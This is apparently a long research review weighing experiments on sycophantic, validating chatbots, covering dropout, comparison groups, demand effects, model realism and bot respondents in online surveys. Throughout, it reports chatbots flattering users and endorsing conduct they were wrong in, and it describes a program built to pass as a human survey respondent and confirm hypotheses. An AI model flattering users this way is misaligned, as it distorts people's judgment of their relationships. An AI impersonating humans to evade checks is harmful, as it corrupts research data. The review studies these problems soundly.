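### Dropouts, missing comparisons and feeling understood

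Of the people assigned to a chatbot, 15.7% did not complete all 12 sessions. Dropout can bias a randomized experiment if different kinds of people leave each group, for example if people who find flattery irritating quit the validating AI. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the AI groups (p = 0.36), which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

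A rough calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. If the satisfaction averages described only the 84% who stayed, the dropouts from the validated group would have to be about one point more satisfied than the dropouts from the neutral group to cancel the gap:

0.19 × 0.843 / 0.157 ≈ 1.0

That seems unlikely. The researchers also included everyone who had provided some data, and filled in missing answers statistically. This method works if the answers people gave are a good guide to the missing ones.

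Comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable. In that group, 10% dropped out, and the published test seems to cover only the three AI groups. The dropout rates also measure different things, since people without a chatbot only had to complete two surveys. They had no task in the three weeks between surveys, so any difference between them and the AI groups could come from spending 12 sessions thinking about one's problems, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

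The no-AI group is also missing from the most interesting comparisons, because its members had no assigned chatbot to compare with their friends and did not fill in the weekly surveys about social satisfaction. The experiment therefore shows that people who used a validating AI reported lower social satisfaction than people who used a neutral one, but not whether either group was less satisfied than it would have been without AI. Perhaps the neutral AI helped people handle their relationships and the validating AI did not.

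Ibrahim and colleagues think the underlying cause is that people come to expect to feel understood without having to explain themselves. They explored this idea in study 3 with a mediation analysis, which estimated how far people's impressions of the chat, including how understood they felt, explained the extra effort they expected with a friend.

Such an analysis needs two links. Random assignment tests whether the chatbot makes people feel understood, but the link from feeling understood to expecting more effort is a correlation. Someone whose sister never listens may feel especially understood by a chatbot and also expect a hard conversation with her. The researchers controlled for how close the two people were, which doesn't capture everything about a relationship. A better test would use a chatbot that shows it understands the user's feelings without approving of what the user did. If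 feeling understood is the cause, this chatbot should also make friends seem like more effort.

### What other trials add about dose and exposure

The studies by Ibrahim and colleagues don't allow a direct comparison between one chat and twelve on any outcome. The effects in study 3 (0.18) and study 4 (0.19) are almost the same size, but they concern different questions. The surveys in study 4 ended when the chats did, so they can't show what happened after people stopped chatting.

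The main trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to showing how effects develop. For four weeks, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers directly altered the model's internal calculations to set how strongly it sought a relationship, in five steps from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. This differs from validation, since a chatbot can be chatty and still disagree, but both make one more pleasant to talk to.

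After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones, but by the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. If people tire of validation in the same way, ratings from a single session exaggerate how much they would like a validating AI after a month.

Attachment followed a different pattern. People's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week with all the chatbots, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the coming goodbye more than growing steadily more attached. After the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more than users of the colder ones did. Among people who had only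 a single chat, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not significant.

That contrast suggests that the effect builds up, but Kirk and colleagues recruited the one-chat and twenty-chat groups separately from the same pool instead of randomly assigning people to them. People who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from people who sign up for a single chat. The month-long group had also used its chatbot recently, while the other group had not used one in the study for a month. Recent use could explain some of the difference even if the effect does not build up.

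Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced the most enjoyment and attachment, and the most extreme version produced less of both. Similarly, in the results on approval, making a default model more sycophantic did not make people like it more. More flattery doesn't necessarily have a proportionally larger effect.

None of this changed people's mental health much. The relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. For emotional health, the interval extended only 0.05 standard deviations on either side of zero. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no effect of validation on emotional well-being.

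Four weeks may be too short to show whether the effects last or build up. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day trial in which participants had fixed tasks and voices. The researchers acknowledge that well-being may not change measurably in that time, and that they had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Their trial therefore could not show whether ChatGPT itself improved or harmed anyone's well-being.

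*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationship topics daily for five days with a chatbot that was given either their earlier chats, their answers to a questionnaire, or no information about them. The researchers found that repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalization did. However, everyone had five conversations, so exposure was not randomized, and the topic changed from day to day, which could also have changed people's ratings.

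Effects may also build up because the chatbot changes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, gave models context from two weeks of people's real use and found that this context often made the models more sycophantic. Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that she thinks of the problem as "compounded over time". The three-week experiment kept the chatbot's stance fixed, and no trial has yet tested how a chatbot that becomes more flattering each week affects people.

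### Does friction between people have value?

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a broader argument about long-term use in a *Science* commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry told Scientific American that advice from real people can be uncomfortable: "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." When a friend says a joke was hurtful, the person who made it learns something about how others react. If a chatbot calls the joke harmless, the person doesn't learn this. Perry argues that the more distorted feedback of this kind people get, the less they know how to get along with others.

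Cheng has a similar worry. She told Stanford University that people's social skills could suffer because AI makes friction easy to avoid. Perry doubts the market will correct this. She writes, in a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, that goals such as personal development "do not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics".

The argument depends on the claims that people learn from friction, that validating AI reduces how much of it they meet, and that their social skills decline as a result. The debugging experiment gives the first claim some support, since students improved their programs far more with a chatbot that tended to correct them. But students can run a program to see whether a fix worked, and it is harder to tell whether a friend's anger is fair. The friction in that experiment also came from a chatbot, so if people can learn from a machine that disagrees with them, the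 remedy may be less agreeable AI rather than more quarrels with friends.

The evidence on the second claim is mixed. People with a validating AI were more inclined to turn to it for advice, so they might hear fewer objections from friends. But they spent no less time with other people, and that time brings friction even when nobody asks for advice. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether using AI at all replaces human contact.

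In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group met more people in person, spent more time socializing and felt slightly less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They still felt less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This is one of the few trials to show an effect that lasted after the treatment ended.

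Some participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. That supports Perry's concern about lost contact, but flattery is probably not the main cause. Most of these people used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and a neutral chatbot can also save someone from asking a colleague.

The claim that people lose social skills has the least evidence. No experiment tested whether people got worse at reading others, apologizing or settling an argument. The closest measures offer little support, since intellectual humility did not fall over three weeks and a single validating chat did not reduce perspective-taking. But the trials studied adults for a few weeks, and the loss Perry describes might take years and could be greatest in teenagers who are still learning these skills.

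The data better fit a narrower version of the argument, that a validating AI may make ordinary friction seem less worth the trouble before it makes anybody worse at handling it. People expected more effort from a friend after one chat, and were a little less satisfied with their social interactions over three weeks. If they eventually start avoiding difficult conversations, their skills could decline from lack of practice. Testing this would require following people for months after random assignment and recording whether they still raise difficult subjects with the people close to them.

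## Could the comparison group or participants' guesses explain the results?

The choice of comparison group explains much of why these experiments seem to disagree. It can't explain everything, because a few small effects also appear when the comparison is a neutral AI. Participants' guesses about what the researchers expected are a less likely explanation. These guesses could hardly produce an effect as large as the one on perceived rightness, but they could account for a good part of the smaller effects. No published validation experiment appears to have measured their influence directly.

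### What each study compared validation with

| Study | AI that disagrees or corrects | Neutral AI | Default model | No AI, or an unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, quarrels | Yes | – | – | – |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | Yes | – | In two of three experiments | Chat about pets |
| Batista and Griffiths, number rule | Yes | Random triples | Yes | – |
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | Yes | – | – | – |
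| Naveed and Fain, policy opinions | Accuracy-first AI | – | Yes | – |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, economic choices | – | – | Yes | No AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Yes | Yes | – | No AI |

No study has every kind of comparison, and the experiments on quarrels have only one. In the live chats, people's perceived rightness averaged about 5.1 after validation and 4.1 after disapproval. Suppose that people who had not talked to any chatbot would have scored 4.7, an invented figure. Then the two chatbots had these effects:

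validation: 5.1 − 4.7 = +0.4

disapproval: 4.1 − 4.7 = −0.6

More than half of the one-point gap would then come from the disapproving chatbot. Cheng and colleagues describe the gap as a 25% increase in perceived rightness, but that percentage is relative to the disapproving group. Relative to 4.7, validation would raise perceived rightness by about 9% and disapproval would lower it by about 13%. Conlon and Schwardmann make the same criticism in a footnote, noting that the design doesn't identify the effect of talking to an AI compared with deciding without one.

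Cheng and colleagues avoided neutral replies because people often took them as approval. In their preprint's example, a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model makes suggestions without questioning X. The model has not taken a side, but the user can easily conclude that it agrees. This is a good reason not to use neutral replies as a baseline, but a weaker reason to have no third group at all. A third group could have described their quarrel and gone straight to the ratings, with no reply to misread.

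Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral AI's replies. They also asked participants how much their chatbot had validated them, both explicitly and implicitly. This check is useful because Cheng and colleagues were worried about implicit approval.

The measured effect depends on whether the comparison group uses a neutral chatbot or no AI. If a neutral chat left people at 4.9 (also invented), the increase from 4.7 to 4.9 would be the effect of talking the quarrel over, and the increase from 4.9 to 5.1 would be the effect of affirmation. A parent wondering whether a teenager should use a chatbot at all needs to know the total increase, while a developer deciding how agreeable to make the chatbot needs to know the effect of affirmation.

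### A validating prompt changes more than validation

Even with an ideal comparison group, a difference in results between two chatbots may not be due to validation. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) explains more generally that changing one feature of a scenario isolates its effect only if participants' beliefs about the rest of the scenario stay the same. For instance, if a survey describes a country as a democracy, participants may also assume it is rich and react to that.

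In a chat, participants don't have to assume anything, because the two chatbots tell them different things. The treatment mixes affirmation, facts, questions and viewpoints. Conlon and Schwardmann measured one part of this mix. Their extra instruction was only about helping users feel confident, but it raised the chatbot's slant toward arguments on the user's side from 29 percentage points to 59.

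Those figures partly reflect what participants wrote, since a chatbot will discuss risks if a user asks about them. So the researchers also examined the chatbots' first replies to 60 standard opening messages. In these replies, the slant was 23 points for the baseline chatbot and 66 for the more sycophantic one. An instruction about confidence had nearly tripled the slant in the arguments before participants could influence the conversation.

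The experiments on quarrels have the same problem. In the live chats, the validating chatbot left out the other person's perspective and was less likely to mention the other person at all. In the vignettes, the arguments in the disapproving replies came from a top-rated Reddit commenter, while those in the validating replies came from GPT-4o. If the commenters argued better, part of the gap reflects the quality of the arguments.

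A developer who makes a product more validating will probably change other features of its responses too, so the combined effect is the relevant one for that decision. Reducing the harm requires knowing which feature causes it. The best attempt so far to find out is the political experiment that ran each chatbot with and without facts.

### How guesses could widen the gap

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) defines a demand effect as bias that occurs when participants infer the purpose of an experiment and answer to help confirm the hypothesis.

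After a chatbot has spent eight turns calling a participant's conduct reasonable, the survey asks whether the participant was in the right or in the wrong. The participant may suspect that the researchers want to see whether the chatbot was persuasive, and answer 6 instead of 5 to be helpful. Someone who talked to the disapproving chatbot may have the same suspicion and answer 3 instead of 4. The gap between their answers would then grow by two points without either of them changing their mind, even if neither knew that the other chatbot existed.

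The expected answer was especially easy to give in the vignette studies. The replies opened with "You are in the wrong" or "You're not in the wrong", and participants later rated how right or wrong their conduct was, so they could repeat the verdict they had read.

Researchers usually try to prevent such guesses by hiding the manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of chatbot they were using. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not that the researchers were varying sycophancy. With these precautions, participants are less likely to guess the hypothesis than the topic. Anyone who rates their view of gun control, discusses it with a chatbot and then rates it again can tell that the study is about changing opinions.

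Asking for a rating before the chat would show which of the two chatbots had changed people's ratings, even without a third group, but it would also draw attention to the purpose of the study. The political experiments provide some evidence that participants' guesses don't explain the results. Users of the default model also gave ratings before and after the chat, so merely expecting it to strengthen their opinions was evidently not enough to produce a clear effect.

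Guesses are also an unlikely explanation for the economic results. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected AI advice to drive people's choices apart. If participants had guessed the same and acted on it, that would have happened, but their choices moved closer together. In most of the tasks, acting on that guess could also have cost them money. The researchers also considered whether the chatbots behaved differently because they detected that they were in a study, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

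### Putting a limit on the bias

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose a way to limit how much such guesses can matter. Researchers deliberately tell some participants that they expect a high answer and others that they expect a low one. If even an open statement barely changes the answers, a vague suspicion should change them less.

Here is how the method could work in the live chats. The averages with a message are invented.

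| Message before the rating | Validated group | Disapproved group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| "We expect you to feel more in the right" | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| "We expect you to feel less in the right" | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The validated group's honest average should lie somewhere between 4.9 and 5.3, and the other group's between 3.9 and 4.2. The smallest and largest gaps that fit these ranges are:

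smallest: 4.9 − 4.2 = 0.7

largest: 5.3 − 3.9 = 1.4

In this example, participants' guesses could explain at most 0.3 points of the one-point gap. This assumes that people don't react to the message by doing the opposite, and that the hints already in the study are no stronger than the message. The second assumption is debatable here, since eight turns of approval might influence people more than one sentence from the researchers.

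de Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 classic tasks, and the distance between the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. de Quidt and colleagues' working paper of 2017 gives the scale of the project as seven preregistered experiments with about 19,000 participants. Most of them came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, according to the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*.

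Applying this average to the validation experiments gives a rough test. If participants in both groups are equally sensitive to what researchers expect, their guesses inflate the gap between them by at most the distance between the bounds.

| Effect | Estimate (d) | Left after subtracting 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived rightness, live chat | 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Repair intention, live chat | 0.26 | 0.13 |
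| Preference for the chatbot's advice, three weeks | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Expected effort with a friend, one chat | 0.18 | 0.05 |

In the worst case, the effect on rightness would still clearly remain, but half of the effect on repair intention could disappear, as could most of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found against a neutral AI. The average behind this estimate comes from tasks such as economic games, not from ratings of one's own conduct. Sensitivity differed between tasks, and a rating with no money at stake may be easier to influence than a choice about money. Only a validation experiment with its own messages could give proper bounds. Cheng and colleagues describe no such test, and neither do Ibrahim and colleagues in their papers on long-term use and on warning labels.

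### Do participants try to please researchers?

Mummolo and Peterson looked for demand effects in five experimental designs from political science, with more than 12,000 participants. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers hoped to find did not change the results. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect.

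Two later projects are closer to the validation experiments because they recruited participants through Prolific, as Cheng, Ibrahim, Conlon and their colleagues did. People on Prolific may have taken part in many studies and become good at guessing hypotheses. But *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no demand effects among 2,254 people, even with explicit hints.

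Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could create a desired result by giving two groups strong hints to respond in opposite ways. In four classic comparisons, the hints never removed or reversed a real difference, whether the participants came from a laboratory, Prolific or Mechanical Turk. But where no difference should have existed, hints could create a statistically significant one in large online samples. This is a reason to be cautious about very small effects in large studies, such as the 0.07-point drop in perceived usefulness that Conlon and Schwardmann found across about 10,000 conversations.

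These findings may be less reassuring than they look, because participants who don't read the hint can't act on it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the researcher Gaurav Sood's argument that demand effects look small because many participants hardly read what is on the screen.

If Sood is right, the evidence applies less well to live chats, which are hard to complete without paying attention. Participants had to write eight messages about their own lives, and only 32 of the 832 people who passed the screening failed the attention check. Conlon and Schwardmann also promised a bonus to the half of participants whose conversations were most engaged and on-topic. People this engaged are more likely to notice what a study is about, but they may also care more about giving a true answer, so their answers would not necessarily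 be more biased.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), the most recent review, concludes that the likely impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough. It recommends bounding their size where doubts remain. Doubts remain for the smaller validation effects, and the test would only require adding a sentence to a survey.

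### A banner that hints at the hypothesis

In their experiment on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues unintentionally ran something like this test. They showed one group a banner stating that validation by the chatbot has "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being". Participants who read this and then had to rate whether they should apologize had a good clue to the hypothesis. Those who wanted to confirm it would report being less willing to make amends and feeling more strongly that they were in the right.

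Neither happened. Repair intention was almost the same with the banner as without it, and the interval excludes a drop of more than about 0.12 standard deviations, which is less than half of the effect in the earlier live chats. Perceived rightness was slightly lower with the banner, if it changed at all, and the interval excludes an increase of more than 0.02. Inattention can't fully explain this, because the banner lowered people's trust in the chatbot.

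The reassurance is limited, though. Some participants may have thought the banner was meant to protect them, and reported more willingness to apologize to show that it had worked. If others tried to confirm the harm, the two tendencies could have cancelled out. The banner also never stated which answer the researchers expected, whereas a message in the bounding method would.

A more serious limit is that everyone in the experiment talked to the validating AI. If eight turns of approval had already made people suspect they were expected to feel in the right, the groups with and without a banner would share that bias, so comparing them would not reveal it. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that an extra hint changes people's answers, but it can't rule out that the chatbot's approval had already hinted at the expected answer.

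The effects on trust are more doubtful, because a banner that warns of undeserved agreement strongly hints at how participants should rate the chatbot's objectivity. Perceived objectivity dropped by only 0.11 standard deviations, which is small enough that a demand effect could account for all of it. Participants' actual opinion of the chatbot may therefore have changed less than the results suggest.

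### Single questions

Perceived rightness, one of the most important outcomes in the research on quarrels, is measured by a single question with seven possible answers. Some people may take "in the right" to mean that they broke no rule, and others that they behaved kindly. Using several questions would partly average out such differences. Repair intention has less of this problem because it combines three questions whose answers agreed fairly well.

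Random misunderstanding doesn't create a gap between groups. It makes answers more scattered, which makes Cohen's d smaller:

observed d = true d × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. If it were 0.6 for the rightness question (an invented value), the observed d of 0.6 would correspond to a true d of about 0.77. Random error therefore can't explain the effect on rightness, and may make it look smaller than it is.

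A misunderstanding that most participants share is a more serious problem. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, one task asked how much money people would want in place of a carbon offset. The wording apparently led participants to answer backwards, with people who valued the offset less giving higher amounts. The researchers noticed this because they had 29 other tasks to compare it with, and they report that it doesn't affect their conclusions. A study with only one question about rightness couldn't make that comparison.

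Averages treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which may not be how people use the scale. Cheng and colleagues ruled out this problem by repeating their analyses with a method that uses only the order of the answers and reaching the same conclusions.

### Unequal dropout

Uneven dropout can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

Suppose 400 people start a chat with the disapproving AI and would have rated their rightness at 4.1 on average. Forty of them find its criticism so unfair that they close the window. These are probably people who feel strongly that they were right, so say they would have answered 6. The average of the remaining 360 is:

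(400 × 4.1 − 40 × 6) / 360 ≈ 3.9

The gap to the validated group is now 0.2 points wider, although the chatbot has not changed anyone's opinion.

In the live chats, too few participants are known to have been lost to affect the result much. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that 32 people failed the attention check, but not how many of them had used each chatbot. In the most extreme case, all 32 had talked to the disapproving chatbot and would have given themselves the top rating of 7. Adding them to a group of 400 would raise its average from 4.1 to 4.3, and the gap between the groups would still be about 0.8. The preprint's participant numbers add up without anyone quitting during the chat, so either nobody quit or the researchers did not count those who did as recruits.

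Missing data could more easily bias the results of the number game, where the share of missing ratings was uneven, and the three-week study, where dropout was higher. Designs in which everyone experiences every condition are partly protected. For example, if one of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants quit, the researchers lost that person's remaining decisions with all kinds of advice, not just one.

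### Changes from the preregistered plan

Ibrahim and colleagues disclose how the analysis of their three-week study differs from the plan they had filed. The plan required them to account for each person's first answers. They left out the first answer about seeking advice, which concerned chatbots in general, but including it led to the same conclusion.

The researchers had also planned to use a model that lets each participant follow a separate trend over the three weeks. The published model lets people differ in their overall level but assumes that everyone in a group follows the same trend. This can make estimates of change look more certain than they are. The plan allowed the simpler model if the fuller one failed to produce a stable solution, but the researchers don't report in the main text whether that happened. The choice of model matters more for claims about week-to-week change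 than for the average difference between groups, but the main result on advice-seeking has an adjusted p-value of 0.034, close enough to the usual limit of 0.05 that a different model could have moved it above the limit.

The preregistered sample for the live chats was also too small for its stated purpose. Cheng and colleagues aimed for 800 people to detect an effect of d = 0.1. With two groups of 400, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.2 or larger. Detecting 0.1 with the same probability would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. The effects on rightness and repair intention were large enough for this not to matter, but it matters more for the finding that validation affected different kinds of people about equally, which takes a larger sample to establish.

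## How closely do the experiments resemble real use?

The live-chat studies closely resemble real use in what people discuss, but not in why they start a conversation or what happens afterwards. Researchers choose the topic, pay people to chat, and ask about their intentions a few minutes later. Some of these differences probably inflate the measured effects and others shrink them, so no single correction would turn the results into estimates for everyday use. The validating chatbots were fairly realistic for 2025, but most participants talked to models that companies have since replaced.

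### Topics, pay and timing

Researchers choose topics on which validation could do harm. Ibrahim and colleagues offered only questionable decisions, and Cheng and colleagues asked for a quarrel resembling one of four examples. Ordinary users seldom bring up such matters. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026. About 6% of them asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those were mainly about relationships:

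0.06 × 0.12 ≈ 0.007

Fewer than 1% of conversations resembled the live chats, which were about quarrels. The effect measured in those chats therefore overstates the effect of validation in an average conversation, though it may not overstate it in conversations about quarrels.

People who ask a chatbot whether to apologize because they can't decide may give its answer more weight than people who need a topic for a paid study, in which case the experiments would underestimate the effects. Payment also keeps people talking who would otherwise have left. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a median of $12 an hour, plus $10 for completing all 12 sessions. Outside a study, people who find flattery irritating can quit and those who enjoy it can chat more often, so giving everyone 12 sessions may overstate the harm to the first group and understate it for the second.

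The chats in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had a four-minute limit, but 87% ended before it. When Conlon and Schwardmann removed the instruction to keep replies to about two sentences, the chatbot's first replies grew from 40 to 84 words, but the share of arguments on the user's side hardly changed (62.3%, compared with 64.3%).

A longer conversation gives users more chances to argue. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of the others. If pushing back makes models give in, short chats understate how much an ordinary model sides with the user. This matters less for a chatbot that researchers instructed to side with the user from the start.

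Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every session, so participants had to explain themselves from scratch each time. Even so, people with the validating AI felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by. A chatbot that remembered earlier sessions might have strengthened that feeling. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), memory has worsened sycophancy in some cases, though the company has no evidence that it does so broadly. Knowing more about a user can also help a model disagree. In an example from Anthropic, a person asked whether their texts were clingy, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered that they were not, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the person had described throughout the conversation. Still, the three-week effects were probably smaller than they would have been with a chatbot that had memory.

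Participants in the live chats discussed past quarrels, and many had probably already settled on a view. Validation may sway people more ten minutes after a fight. But the participants rated their quarrel before anyone else could disagree with the chatbot, whereas people outside a study can hear other opinions before they act. In Anthropic's sample, 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals.

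Measuring intentions probably exaggerates the effect on behaviour. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another intend to apologize. If half of those people in each group do apologize, and nobody else does, the groups differ by 10 percentage points in intentions but only 5 in apologies. The economic experiment avoided this problem in most of its tasks by paying people according to what they chose.

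### Were the validating models realistic?

Cheng and colleagues report that their validating chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversation histories. This comparison may overstate how sycophantic the ordinary models are if the histories included the validating chatbot's earlier replies, because the ordinary models were then continuing a conversation in which the chatbot had already supported the user. Anthropic uses this technique, called prefilling, as a deliberately hard test because its models tend to stay consistent within a conversation.

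Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with 102 other models includes those behind the leading chat services of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers gave every model the same hidden prompt and the same 60 opening messages, one for each of the two leanings in each of the 30 tasks. They then scored the arguments for and against the user's leaning in the first replies.

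The baseline chatbot was more sycophantic than 73.5% of the 102 models, though the researchers consider it comparable to the average. The more sycophantic version exceeded all of them. Models had not become more sycophantic since 2024, and changing how long three of them reasoned shifted the results by only a few percentage points.

The finding that ordinary advice brought people's choices closer together therefore applies to products people can use, but the null result is for a more sycophantic chatbot that no company in the comparison sold. In the experiments on quarrels, the unrealistic chatbot was the one that condemned what people did whatever they told it. People would have a hard time finding such a model, though they can easily find one that approves of what they did.

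In the 102-model comparison, 26.9% of cases had replies with no argument on either side, and the researchers scored these as balanced. A reply that only calls the user's plan excellent would therefore count as balanced, although separate scores for agreement and flattery showed no upward trend either. The messages also concerned tasks such as tax estimates and savings, and a model that gives balanced replies about taxes may still favor one side in a family quarrel.

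The baseline chatbot's prompt also mentioned a research study, but removing that sentence changed the share of supporting arguments only slightly, from 64.3% to 62.0% (p = 0.34).

An experimental chatbot is instructed to validate people in every conversation, whereas Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. For these figures, a language model judged whether Claude pushed back where appropriate, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and was frank. If sycophancy shifted a user's judgment by one point whenever it occurred, the average shift across relationship conversations would be a quarter of a point.

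These rates are compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that models sided with 51% of Reddit posters. Cheng and colleagues sampled only posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and they counted any explicit endorsement. Anthropic counted only excessive validation, in conversations where many users may have had a good case. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade its own product, and had people check only a small subset of the grades.

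### The models people talked to

| Experiment | Models in the conversations |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | GPT-4o |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | GPT-4o, in a version from November 2024 |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini |
| Batista and Griffiths, number rule | GPT-5.1 |
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | GPT-4.1 |

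Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026, using a model that was already more than a year old. No published experiment on validation appears to have had people talk to the models behind the leading products of September 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann tested those models only by sending them standard messages, so their results show how the models reply but not how people react.

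Using an older model is less of a problem when researchers set its stance themselves, because these experiments test the effects of validation, not how often a product provides it. But newer models may be better at validating, as the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o in the economic tasks suggests.

The default behaviour of AI models can also change within months. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial relationship conversations in which users push back. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, because much else changed between the two models.

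### Who took part

Most participants were US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were fluent in English and 38 years old on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 43 on average, compared with 48 for all US adults, and 59% had a college degree, compared with 34% of all US adults. Ibrahim and colleagues matched participants in their three-week experiment to the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but those participants may still not be typical in how they use AI.

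In a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, Britain and Canada, about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*). Frequent users may respond differently from newcomers. In the economic tasks, ordinary AI advice moderated weekly users' choices more than other people's.

The results may not carry over to other cultures, as both Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams acknowledge. For example, if people expect the younger sibling to apologize regardless of who was at fault, feeling in the right may have little influence on whether someone apologizes. Feeling understood by a chatbot may also matter less to people who don't usually discuss their problems with friends. These experiments tested neither possibility.

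A larger gap is that none of the main experiments on validation included anyone under 18, so they provide no direct evidence about the group that New York's ban on flattery is meant to protect. In a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly a third of US teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious.

The experiments also show little about people in acute distress, because their results are averages over mostly healthy adults discussing ordinary quarrels. Cheng and colleagues designed theirs to keep risks low, and they suggest that effects outside the laboratory could be far more severe, because models also endorse actions more harmful than those participants discussed. Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. These people may have nobody to correct a bad answer.

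### Participants who may not be people

Online experiments depend on the respondents being human, but software can easily pass for a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that gives a language model an invented identity, including age, income and education, and a memory of its earlier answers. The program pauses as if reading, moves the mouse, and types with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

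An attention check therefore can't establish that a participant is human. Ibrahim and colleagues also excluded people whom Prolific flagged for finishing "inhumanly quickly", but a program that imitates human reading times would pass this check too.

Automated respondents could bias a validation experiment in either direction. If they ignore the chat when answering, they dilute the effect. But Westwood also found that the program could infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it, which could inflate the effect, as demand effects can with human participants.

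The size of the problem depends on how many survey responses come from AI programs. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used five tests to detect them, including one for unnatural typing and others with instructions in transparent text that only software would read. On Prolific, 6% of 200 respondents failed at least one test, not significantly more than the 2.4% of people who failed when taking the survey in person. On Mechanical Turk, 41% failed. The tests never caught one program whose designer knew them in advance, but the program cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1.

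A rough worst case shows what 6% could do to the live-chat results. If automated respondents make up a share s of the sample, the gap among real people is:

(observed gap − s × automated gap) / (1 − s)

If every automated respondent gave the top rating for rightness after validation and the bottom rating after disapproval, a gap of 6 points, the one-point gap in rightness would shrink to about 0.7 among real people. The same extreme pattern on repair intention would cut the half-point gap to about 0.14. If the automated answers on repair differed by only 2 points, the gap would still be about 0.4. A few automated respondents could therefore hardly explain the effect on rightness, but the effect on repair intention depends more on how many there were and how extreme their answers were.

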